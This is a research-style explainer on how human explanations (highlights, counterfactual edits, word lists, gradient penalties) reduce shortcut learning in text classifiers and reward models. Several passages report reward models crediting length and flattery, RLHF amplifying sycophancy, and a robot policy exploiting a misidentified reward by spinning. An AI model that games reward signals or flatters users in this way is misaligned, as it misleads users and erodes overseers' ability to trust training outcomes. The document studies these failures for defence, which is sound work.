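# Human explanations as a defence against shortcuts, from text classifiers to reward models

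## Why labels alone cannot rule out a shortcut

Most machine-learning systems that sort or score things learn from examples that people have labelled. An annotator reads a film review and marks it positive, or reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the marks. The label records the annotator's verdict but not how they reached it. Since 2007 researchers have tried asking annotators for their reasons as well and using those reasons in training, hoping the model will rely on the same evidence as the annotators. Early experiments with text classifiers gave mixed results. In 2025 and 2026 the idea returned in the training of reward models, which score chatbot answers and through those scores shape how chatbots behave. The worry there is that models give credit for length, style and flattery. How far the earlier results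 apply to reward models depends on what a reason adds to a label, which is easiest to see in a small classifier.

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews. It counts words and gives each word a positive or negative weight. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" received large positive weights. So did "spielberg", because reviewers tend to like Steven Spielberg's films, while "seagal", the name of an actor in martial-arts films, received a more negative weight than "failure". A director's name is a *spurious feature*, a property of the input that goes with the right label in the training data but does not make the label right. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by a model, that relies on a spurious feature. Relying on "spielberg" becomes a problem when Spielberg makes a bad film. Wang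 and Culotta had two annotators judge whether, all else being equal, they would expect a given word to decide the label. The annotators agreed about 96% of the time, so people find the distinction easy to draw, but the labels on the sentences do not contain it.

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts, so Spielberg's name goes with praise in both. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy case in which a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could pass a test on similar pictures by using shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. This network had learned position, and its accuracy fell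 to chance when the objects moved. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) states formally that if several rules do nearly equally well on a data distribution, their predictions on more samples from that distribution cannot single one out. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information that the desired behaviour requires. Enlarging the dataset does not close this gap if the new examples repeat the old regularities.

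### Reward models and the policies trained on them

A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences to score or compare responses, which developers then use to train another model. Its training data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a mark for the better one. The usual recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) is the score of response A, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

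P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has a probability of 0.88. Training searches for the scoring function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change these probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

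A *scalar reward model* outputs a single number per response. A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes its reasons before giving a verdict, often by comparing two responses directly. Both can undergo *outcome-only training*, which uses only preference labels. A generative model trained this way receives its reward when its verdict matches the label, whatever reasons it wrote.

The *policy* is the language model that developers train to score well under the reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training maximises the policy's expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the ideal solution of that problem, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the response's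 reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Any feature that raises r becomes more common, including one that raises r by mistake.

### Two rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a response has only two properties, quality and length, and the reward model is r = a × quality + b × length. In every training pair, the better response is 1 higher on both, so its score is higher by a + b. If annotators pick the better response 88% of the time, the best fit is any choice of a and b that adds up to 2. A model that uses only quality (a = 2, b = 0), one that uses only length (a = 0, b = 2) and an even mixture (a = 1, b = 1) all fit the labels equally well.

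If the better response in a new pair is 1 unit higher in quality but 2 units shorter, the difference in score is a − 2b.

| Rule (a, b) | Probability for the better response, training pairs | Probability for the better response, new pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.02 |

A million more labels on pairs of the original kind would only determine a + b more precisely. Gradient descent does not favour quality either. The loss depends only on a + b, so each step moves a and b by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged. A model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and gets the new pair wrong. The rule a model learns therefore depends on its starting point, which in a real network means its pretraining and random seed.

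Eisenstein and colleagues saw something like this in real preference data. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in random seeds. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, mean accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 candidate responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Near-ties may account for some of these differences, but they would not explain why one model's top-scoring response got clearly lower scores from models with other pretraining seeds. These models are small by present standards, though the arithmetic above does not depend on size.

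Training a policy makes the problem worse, because the policy generates exactly the responses on which the rules disagree. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer by 1. Optimising under (0, 2), with β = 1, multiplies the odds of the longer one by e², about 7.4, while optimising under (2, 0) leaves their relative odds unchanged. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models and then policies for simulated robots. For a task in which an arm must reach a target, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons, and it classified 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. The policy trained on it folded the arm, spun fast and succeeded 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The reward model still scored the spinning far above the successful reaching.

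### What a reason adds

A *rationale* is any human explanation of a label. It may be a written explanation or a *highlight*, which marks the part of the input that justifies the label. A *critique* is a written explanation of what is good or bad in a response, or of why one response is better than another.

Suppose the annotator adds, "A is better because it is correct." In the two-feature example, this gives information about pairs that nobody has labelled. It implies that A would still win if both responses had the same length, so a must be positive, which rules out the length-only rule. On a weak reading, the sentence means that correctness counted, so (1, 1) remains possible, even though it gives the wrong answer on the new pair. On a strong reading, only correctness counted, so b is zero and only (2, 0) remains. People rarely specify which they mean, so the choice has to be built into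 the training method.

A label on the right pair could also rule out the shortcut. For example, a label on a pair with a short correct answer and a long wrong one would distinguish a rule based on correctness from one based on length, without any explanation. Explanations are worth collecting when such pairs are rare, or when nobody knows beforehand which features to separate. Real responses have thousands of properties, and a reason in the strong sense rules out at once all those it doesn't name.

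The closest experimental test of this example comes from robotics. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in training, and the colours were swapped at test time. Every label came with the reason that the cube is larger. Their method turns the reason into a direction in the model's internal representation and splits the reward into a part along that direction and a remainder. The loss, which implements the strong reading, trains the first part to account for the preference and penalises any difference between the two options in the remainder. A baseline in the same experiment roughly implements the weak reading by keeping the ordinary loss and adding a second that also ranks the options by the stated reason.

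On colour-swapped pairs of the picking task, accuracy with labels alone rose from 0.57 with 200 labels per task to 0.69 with 2,000, probably because the larger cube had the other colour in the second task of the training mix, so the pooled labels carried some information about size. The weak version rose from 0.54 to 0.76, and the strong version from 0.73 to 0.91. When only a quarter of 1,000 pairs had reasons, the strong version still reached 0.78.

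The strong reading can also be too strong. In another of their tests, background colour was the spurious feature and the preferences had four or five different reasons behind them. A looser constraint, which required only that the stated reason outweigh everything else, did better on both tasks (0.79 against 0.71, and 0.90 against 0.76). Judgements of chatbot answers look more like this case, since an answer can win for several reasons and an annotator will usually mention one or two. All the reasons in these experiments were also true, because a program wrote them, but human annotators may give false ones.

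### Whose bias it is

The shortcuts described so far came from the learner. In Tien and colleagues' experiment, the true reward generated the comparisons, and nothing in the labels favoured spinning. In a *learner-side shortcut*, a model relies on a feature more than the human labels warrant. *Annotator-side bias* is a preference for the unwanted feature in the human labels themselves.

A preference for longer responses can come from both the annotators and the model. Suppose the annotators follow the weights (1.5, 0.5). Shown two equally good responses, they pick the longer one 62% of the time instead of 50%. A model that has settled on (1, 1) fits the same training labels but picks the longer one 73% of the time. Of the 23 points above 50%, 12 come from the annotators and 11 from the model. Separating the two requires people and the model to judge the same *counterfactual pair*, two inputs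 that differ in one chosen property and are otherwise as alike as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs for five features. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36), which suggests that the model's preference for them came from the learner.

There is evidence that annotators contribute to the problem too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen ones in preference datasets, although that alone does not prove bias, since a longer answer is sometimes better. The evidence of bias is clearer for *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human preference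 data in which responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Shapira and colleagues show that if responses that endorse a user's false belief earn a higher average reward than responses that correct it, even mild optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. More varied labels would not fix this, because the model would learn the annotators' bias more accurately from them.

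An explanation can help with a learner-side shortcut by naming the feature that mattered, as it did for the cubes. It fails if it is too vague to exclude anything ("A is just better"), or if the model learns to produce the explanation but still bases its verdict on length. Requiring explanations may also reduce annotator-side bias by making annotators look again and by letting a second person discard labels whose stated reasons do not hold up. But annotators swayed by length will seldom give length as their reason.

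Psychologists have known for decades that people can be wrong about why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recalls an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that did not exist. Wu then ran a similar test on preference annotation, in which fifty participants compared chatbot answers. On a fifth of the trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials, and their justifications were indistinguishable in length and timing from genuine ones. Inattention surely accounts for part of this, since the page no longer showed the two answers side by side. Some justifications did fit the original choice,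 but others praised the substituted answer for its content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue more generally that annotators often construct a preference on the spot because someone has asked for one. The reason they give for such a preference can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what produced the label.

### Four ways into training

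*Rationale supervision* is training in which human or model-written explanations enter the loss or the reward. They can enter in four ways.

- As a constraint on what the model is sensitive to: the loss penalises a model whose output depends on things outside the stated reason, as in the cube experiment or in penalties on the input gradient (how much the output moves when a given word changes).
- As altered training examples: a person or a language model rewrites an input so that it differs in the named respect, and the new pair joins the training data, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, apply to reward models with a language model, not people, naming the qualities that matter.
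- As text to be predicted: the model learns to write the explanation as well as the label.
- As a standard for grading the model's own reasons: a generative reward model writes a critique, and part of its training reward depends on how well that critique agrees with a human one.

Besides giving the model new information, all four add a loss term, extra data or extra text, any of which might improve a model even if the explanations were nonsense. Hwang and colleagues varied the wording of their reasons and how many pairs had one, but every reason remained true. The stricter check is a *random-explanation control*, a comparison run that replaces the real explanations with irrelevant ones to test whether their content matters.

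## Highlighted evidence in film reviews and sentence pairs

In the earliest experiments, annotators highlighted evidence. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used film reviews already labelled positive or negative. One of the three researchers highlighted the words and phrases that supported the label in 1,800 reviews, averaging eight or nine passages per review. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark the passages most likely to make someone see the film or avoid it, and they could skim plot summaries and leave some evidence unmarked. The purpose was to save labelling effort, because a classifier normally needs many labelled reviews to learn which of a long review's many features account for its label.

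### Contrast examples

Deleting a highlighted passage from a review produces a *contrast example*. If the passage was evidence that the review is positive, a good classifier should be less confident that the remaining text is positive. That text may still be positive overall, so Zaidan and colleagues did not give it the opposite label. They required only that the classifier be more confident about the original review than about the contrast example.

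Their classifier was a support vector machine (SVM), which here works with word weights, like the "spielberg" classifier, and labels a review positive if they add up to more than zero. Let w be the weights, x the words of the review, v the words of the contrast example, and y the label (+1 or −1). An ordinary SVM looks for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that satisfy this condition for every training review:

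y (w · x) ≥ 1

The highlights add a second condition, in which μ is the size of the required gap:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

Both conditions are soft, so training can violate them but incurs a penalty, which is set separately for the second condition. Everything outside the highlight cancels out in the second condition, so it sets a minimum on the combined weight of the highlighted words. It also has the same form as the first condition, which let Zaidan and colleagues feed the differences x − v to existing SVM software as extra training examples.

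Suppose the review "Spielberg directs an enchanting romance" is labelled positive, with "enchanting" highlighted, and only "Spielberg" and "enchanting" can carry weight, s and e respectively. The label requires s + e ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are s = 0.5 and e = 0.5, so the director's name gets half the total weight. The contrast example, "Spielberg directs a romance", adds the condition e ≥ μ. With μ = 0.8, the solution becomes e = 0.8 and s = 0.2. With μ = 1, the name gets no weight.

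This is a version of the weak reading from the previous section, since the other words may still count. "Spielberg" loses weight only because "enchanting" now contributes most of the score and SVM training keeps the weights as small as the constraints allow. If μ is 0.5 or less, the highlight changes nothing. A longer highlight, such as "an enchanting romance", would constrain only the sum of its words' weights, and the other training reviews would determine how that sum is split between the words.

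When Zaidan and colleagues trained on 1,600 reviews, adding highlights raised accuracy on 200 held-out reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%. The gain is seven or eight reviews, but it is an average over nine overlapping training sets and was statistically significant. Highlighting only half of the training reviews gave 91.7%. Keeping a random share of the highlights on every review, to imitate a lazy annotator, worked about as well as keeping all the highlights on a share of the reviews. But the highlights could not replace the rest of the text, since an SVM trained on the highlighted passages alone did worse than one trained on reviews with those passages removed.

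In timing tests with four people, labelling and highlighting together took 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long as labelling alone. If highlighting doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take about as long to produce as 1,600 labelled ones, and they gave slightly higher accuracy (89.3% against 88.5%). This advantage might not hold for the person who needed 4.5 times as long.

The timing tests also showed that a highlight marks where the evidence is but leaves the reader to work out whether it is praise or criticism. When two annotators disagreed about whether reviews were positive or negative, four of the passages one had highlighted as praise overlapped with passages the other had highlighted as criticism. One was a sentence that conceded a film's "numerous flaws" before saying that the film came together.

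### Modelling the annotator

Contrast examples require removing the evidence cleanly. That is easy for a list of words, but a marked region of a photograph has no natural blank value to replace it. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, avoided the problem by modelling how people highlight. Their method fits a classifier's word weights together with a few parameters for the annotator's habits, such as how long the highlights tend to be, whether they stop at punctuation, and how strongly a word's weight affects its chance of being highlighted. Training favours weights that make both the labels and the highlights probable.

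They deliberately left out any parameter that would let the model learn directly that people tend to highlight "great". Such a parameter would have let the model predict the highlights well without changing how it classified reviews. Because the parameter was missing, the model could account for frequent highlights on "great" only by raising the word's weight in the classifier.

Zaidan and Eisner also had to balance predicting highlights against classifying reviews. A set of 100 reviews has 100 labels but about 74,000 words, each inside or outside a highlight. When they gave the highlight decision for every word full weight, the model got better at predicting highlights but noticeably worse at classifying reviews, so they scaled the highlight term down by a factor of 50 to 300. With 100 training reviews from each of four annotators, highlights then raised accuracy from 70–73% to 74–77%. The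 older contrast method raised it from 70–72% to 72–75% on the same reviews.

*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that machine-generated highlights were as helpful as human ones, so people may not be necessary for this task. One explanation is that most of what a highlight adds in a film review is general knowledge about which words express an opinion, which a program can get from other sources.

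### From film reviews to other domains

The tests so far used reviews from the same collection as the training data, where a shortcut would still work. They show that highlights help a classifier learn from fewer examples, but provide little evidence about whether it relies less on spurious features. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) examined this directly by training on 1,200 of the same highlighted film reviews and testing on other kinds of text, including Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets.

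Contrast examples raised the SVM's accuracy from 55.7% to 74.8% on Yelp and from 50.9% to 68.7% on Amazon, but only from 75.2% to 79.1% on film reviews, which was not statistically significant. The Yelp and Amazon gains probably overstate the method's benefit, because the SVM without highlights was barely better than chance on those datasets, and a better baseline would have left less room for improvement. Katakkar and colleagues fixed μ and both penalties at 1 instead of tuning them, and the SVM without highlights did worse on film reviews with 1,200 training examples than with 900.

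The results for pretrained language models are more informative. Katakkar and colleagues used BERT, released in 2018, and ELECTRA, a similar but later model, and tried two ways of adding the highlights. In the first, the model predicts both the label and which words a person would highlight. In the second, one component learns to select such words and another predicts the label from only the selected words. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

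| Model and test set | Labels only | Label plus tagging | Label from picked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.4 |
| BERT, Amazon | 78.1 | 83.5 | 92.3 |
| BERT, Yelp | 86.8 | 85.7 | 91.6 |
| BERT, tweets | 70.6 | 73.2 | 68.6 |
| ELECTRA, film reviews | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| ELECTRA, Amazon | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| ELECTRA, Yelp | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| ELECTRA, tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

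The stricter method, which hides everything except the picked words, did best by a wide margin on Amazon and Yelp but slightly worse than labels alone on tweets. ELECTRA's accuracy did not improve on film reviews but rose by almost 16 points on Yelp, which makes it the clearest case of a benefit that an ordinary test would miss. As in the 2007 experiment, a fraction of the highlights was enough. BERT reached 85.3% on Amazon with tagging on only a quarter of the reviews, slightly more than with tagging on all of them.

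It is less certain why the highlights transferred. Katakkar and colleagues point out that many highlighted words from the film reviews also occur in the other datasets (78% for Yelp, 46% for Amazon and 31% for tweets), and that 50–65% of these are mostly associated with the same label as in the film reviews. But with two possible labels, about half would match by chance. For Amazon, where BERT gained most, 48% matched. They also did not test irrelevant highlights, so some of the benefit might come from the extra training task or from shortening the input.

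### Sentence pairs

The same methods failed on natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Katakkar and colleagues used 6,318 sentence pairs with highlights, all entailments or contradictions. On MultiNLI, a collection of pairs from other kinds of text, BERT did about as well with highlights as without, but ELECTRA got worse. On one part of that collection, ELECTRA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 86.5 to 81.9 with tagging and to 77.1 when it saw only the picked words.

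They offer as an explanation that annotators highlighted 21% of the vocabulary at least once in the film reviews, compared with 80% in the sentence pairs. "Amazing" is nearly always praise, so a classifier that learns to rely on it in one review can use it in the next. What "water" indicates in a sentence pair depends on both sentences. It supports an entailment if both mention a dog drinking water and may support a contradiction if only one does. A highlight marks the word but not this relation between the sentences. Judgements of chatbot answers seem closer to the sentence pairs than to the film reviews, because whether "Paris" counts for or against an answer depends on the question.

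Highlights can even reinforce a shortcut. Models often treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign of entailment. Katakkar and colleagues measured this overlap in their training pairs by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words. It averaged 0.25 for entailments and 0.16 for contradictions. Among highlighted words alone, the averages were 0.30 and 0.09. This wider gap makes the misleading feature easier to use for a model that concentrates on the highlighted words.

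Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, had more success with a different method. BERT classifies a sentence pair from a summary of its words, and attention weights determine how much each word contributes to that summary. Each set of weights, called an attention head, sums to 1. Stacey and colleagues defined a target that divides the weight equally among the words from the human explanation and gives all other words zero, and added the squared distance from that target to the training loss. One of their examples has the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed." The relevant words are "dog" (in both sentences), "swims" and "sleeping", so each of the four has a target of 0.25. A head that put half its attention on a full stop and an eighth on each relevant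 word would incur a penalty of 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or about 0.31.

They trained on about 550,000 pairs and averaged results over 25 random seeds. Supervising three of BERT's twelve final heads worked best, probably because the heads have different functions and some work better unsupervised. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 90.2% on ordinary test pairs and by just under one percentage point on both parts of MultiNLI, to 73.4% and 73.2%. On HANS, a test set built so that common shortcuts fail, it rose from 56.8% to 58.4%. It did not improve on a set of deliberately difficult pairs, where BERT was at chance level with or without supervision. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on ordinary test pairs was only 0.1 points. Words taken from written explanations worked nearly as well as highlights, and combining the two worked slightly better than using either alone.

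These gains are small, but Stacey and colleagues checked where they came from by running a version of the random-explanation control that shuffled the attention targets within each sentence. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell to 89.5%, below the model with no explanations, and the two MultiNLI scores fell to 71.5% and 71.2%. BERT normally gives most of its attention to the hypothesis, and supervision moved much of it to the premise, so the benefit might have come from that shift alone. But shuffling within each sentence leaves each sentence's share of the target unchanged and should have produced the same shift. Since accuracy fell instead, the choice of words mattered.

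The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Across Katakkar and colleagues' five seeds, BERT's scores on MultiNLI had standard deviations of two to three points, so a one-point improvement would have been undetectable. ELECTRA's losses are too large for this variation to explain. A more likely cause is the method, as Katakkar and colleagues suggest, since both of their methods train a component to predict the highlights, while attention supervision only directs the classifier towards them.

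### Edits that flip the label

Annotators can give more information by rewriting an example than by highlighting it. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, keeping the text coherent and changing no more than necessary. Some workers swapped adjectives and ratings, and others suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around a word. The researchers then added each edited review to the training data with the opposite label.

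In the earlier example, an editor might produce "Spielberg directs a tedious romance", labelled negative. If t is the weight of "tedious", the SVM's weights must now satisfy s + e ≥ 1 and s + t ≤ −1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are e = 1, t = −1 and s = 0. The name gets zero weight without anyone having to choose a gap μ, because the words the editor left unchanged now occur equally often with both labels.

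Kaushik and colleagues' results for a small neural network (a bidirectional LSTM) fit this account. Trained on original reviews, it classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. Trained on edited reviews alone, it classified 89.1% of edited reviews correctly but only 62.5% of originals. Reliance on the unedited parts would explain the low accuracy on originals, since an edited review keeps the original's background but has the opposite label, which reverses the spurious correlations. Training on both sets together cancels these correlations, and accuracy rose to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews.

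For sentence pairs, the edits removed a well-known shortcut. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis could label 69% of the original pairs correctly, far above chance for three classes, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits such as using negation for contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues had workers change only the premise, so the same hypothesis appeared with different labels. After training on the combined data, the hypothesis-only classifier did little better than guessing. But edits had much the same difficulty on inference as highlights, because removing this shortcut did not guarantee better performance elsewhere. Katakkar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues in which models trained on such edited pairs generalised no better than models trained on unedited ones.

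Edits and highlights seem to draw on the same information. In a 2021 follow-up, summarised by Katakkar and colleagues, Kaushik and colleagues corrupted random words in the training text. Corrupting words that either edits or highlights had marked as evidence reduced accuracy both on familiar text and in new domains, while corrupting other words often improved accuracy in new domains. This is good evidence that people had identified the parts of the text that a classifier should rely on.

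The main drawback of edits is the time they take. Workers spent about five minutes on each revised review, so the 1,707 in the training set took about 140 hours. Two people who edited the same review also tended to change different words, with an overlap of about 26% on average and 16% for the longest reviews. A reviewer usually expresses the verdict several times, and an editor has to change enough of the review to reverse the overall impression, whereas the 2007 annotators could leave evidence unmarked without harm.

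### Lists of words

If an edit is useful mostly because it identifies a few opinion words, people could list those words instead. Wang and Culotta (2020) tried this in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*. A program replaced each listed word with an antonym from a dictionary and flipped the label, so that a complaint about a free book that "sounded boring" became praise for a free book that "sounded interesting". Their classifier had treated "free" as negative because the word was common in bad reviews of e-books, and the swaps moved its weight from −1.41 to −0.92. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a simple word-weight classifier on film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset.

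| Extra training examples | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonym swaps, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonym swaps, 65 words chosen by people | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Antonym swaps, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Human-edited reviews | 81.8 | 86.9 |

Wang and Culotta's results support a weaker claim than the one in their introduction, that about 50 words gave accuracy comparable to 1,700 human edits. They report that performance levels off at about 100 words, and even the 282-word list scored slightly below the human edits. The gap was wider with an LSTM, at 80.3% against 86.7%. The test may slightly favour human edits, because the same crowd of workers produced the edited reviews for training and for testing. Still, a list of a few hundred words recovered most of the benefit and takes far less time than 140 hours of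 rewriting.

The swaps also lowered scores on original reviews by four points or more. Wang and Culotta attribute the drop to the model relying less on spurious features that had helped on that test. But human edits reduced reliance on the same features without lowering scores, so clumsy substitutions are probably a better explanation. More natural rewriting seems to help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make looser and more varied changes to reviews, and in some settings training on these worked better than training on human edits.

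Word lists can also be reused. In the study that found the "spielberg" problem, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier on 200 to 300 human judgements to tell genuine words from spurious ones, and it lost little accuracy when they moved it to a new domain. These methods all rely on words that keep their meaning across texts and have antonyms in a dictionary. Wang and Culotta acknowledge that even sorting news by topic would need a different notion of "antonym", and a correct step in an argument has no obvious antonym.

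### Which highlights help

By 2021 most attempts to raise accuracy with highlights had failed or raised it very little. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) asked whether the highlights were partly to blame. They measured the *sufficiency* of highlights by hiding everything else and counting how often a trained model still got the right answer. In one example from MultiRC, a dataset of questions about short passages, the question is how many people a girl named Susan called to invite to a party. The passage says that she called all of her friends, and elsewhere that she has five. A model that chose its own evidence missed the sentence giving the number and answered wrongly, but it answered correctly when given only the human highlights.

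On MultiRC, BERT's accuracy was 68% on full passages and 74% on highlights alone. BERT got 26% of cases wrong from the highlights, but would have got 27% of those right from the full passage. By these figures, using only the highlights corrected BERT's answer in about 13% of all cases and made it wrong in about 7%. A training method that treats every highlight as equally good will learn from both the helpful and the harmful ones.

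Sufficiency is also hard to measure fairly. Text with most of its words missing is unlike the model's training data, so highlights seem less useful than they are. Training the model on such text as well solves that problem but can introduce another. In e-SNLI, the source of the highlighted sentence pairs in both inference studies above, annotators followed different highlighting instructions depending on the label they had chosen. The pattern of highlighting can therefore become a spurious feature that reveals the label regardless of what the words mean. After this extra training, BERT's accuracy on e-SNLI highlights came close to 100%, and Carton and colleagues think this leakage is the probable reason.

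Even a sufficient highlight is useful only if the model can find similar evidence by itself, because nobody highlights the inputs it receives after training. Carton and colleagues tested how accurately a model would have to do this by dropping words from the human highlights and adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, the highlights lost their advantage over the full passage once about 40% of the highlighted words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less damage. On e-SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a model would have to recover more than 90% of the highlighted words to benefit.

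They changed the training accordingly, including by adjusting the penalty for missed words relative to superfluous ones, selecting whole sentences where that suited the task, and ignoring highlights that were not sufficient. The improvement was 3% on MultiRC and 0.4% on e-SNLI, roughly in line with the sufficiency measurements.

Missing highlights do more harm the more strictly a method excludes unmarked text. This explains why omissions hurt the models that Carton and colleagues studied, even though the 2007 result was that a lazy annotator does almost as well as a thorough one. In an SVM with contrast examples, a missing highlight means one condition fewer, and the classifier can still use the words concerned. In the models that Carton and colleagues studied, the part that predicts the label receives only the text that the first part selects, so the model learns to leave out evidence that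 the annotator forgot to mark.

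## Penalising sensitivity to marked features

Annotators can also mark the parts of an input that should have no effect on the label, which is sometimes easier than marking the parts that should. A plant scientist may be unsure which spots on a leaf are early signs of disease but certain that the background of the photograph is irrelevant. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses such annotations to train neural networks. It penalises the input gradient at the marked parts, so that a slight change to a marked pixel barely changes the output.

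The contrast examples in Zaidan and colleagues' experiment set a minimum on the contribution of the highlighted words. Ross and colleagues considered a similar requirement for networks, that gradients be large wherever the evidence is, but rejected it. A good classifier's output barely responds to small changes in an example far from the boundary between two classes, so a small gradient on real evidence can be correct, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. The gradient on an irrelevant feature, however, should be zero for every example.

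### The three-part loss

For one training example, let x_d be an input value (a pixel, say), p_k the probability that the network gives to class k, and y the correct class. The *mask* A_d is 1 if someone has marked x_d as irrelevant in this example and 0 otherwise. With θ for the network's weights, training minimises

−log p_y + λ₁ Σ_d (A_d × ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

with the first two parts summed over all examples. Ross and colleagues call these parts "right answers" and "right reasons". The third is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the weights small and the network's function smooth.

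The mask can differ between examples, because a pixel that shows background in one photograph may show the object in another. Unmarked examples contribute only the ordinary loss. Ross and colleagues chose to penalise sensitivity to the marked inputs, rather than delete them, because people's marks may be imprecise.

A two-class logistic model makes the penalty easy to calculate. Let p = σ(w · x) be the probability of one class. The derivative of log p with respect to x_d is (1 − p)w_d, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p w_d. The penalised quantity is their sum:

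(1 − 2p) w_d

This is zero at p = 0.5 and approaches w_d in size as the model becomes certain of either class. With w_d = 1, its square is 0.04 at p = 0.6, 0.58 at p = 0.88 and 0.96 at p = 0.99, so the penalty falls mainly on confident predictions. A penalty on the log probability of the predicted class alone would nearly vanish for those predictions, because 1 − p is close to zero. But the model can also reduce the penalty by becoming less confident about everything. Ross and colleagues found that with a very large λ₁ the network did no better than guessing.

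In the earlier two-feature reward model, the labels fixed the sum a + b at 2 but did not determine how it was split between the weights for quality (a) and length (b). Suppose someone marks the length input as irrelevant. Every rule that fits the labels has p = 0.88, so each training pair now adds a penalty of 0.58 × λ₁ × b². If we ignore weight decay, any positive λ₁ then selects a = 2 and b = 0 without requiring new pairs.

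With real networks, λ₁ is harder to choose. Developers usually pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation data. If those data contain the same spurious feature, the chosen penalty will be too weak, because models that use the shortcut score better. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal. In their tests, this value also gave the highest accuracy on data without the spurious feature, and making it ten times larger or smaller made little difference.

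### Planted features

Their main test, Decoy MNIST, adds a spurious feature to a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image has a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner, and the square's shade indicates the digit. In the test images the shade is random. A small network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Masking the squares and applying the penalty brought test accuracy back to this baseline.

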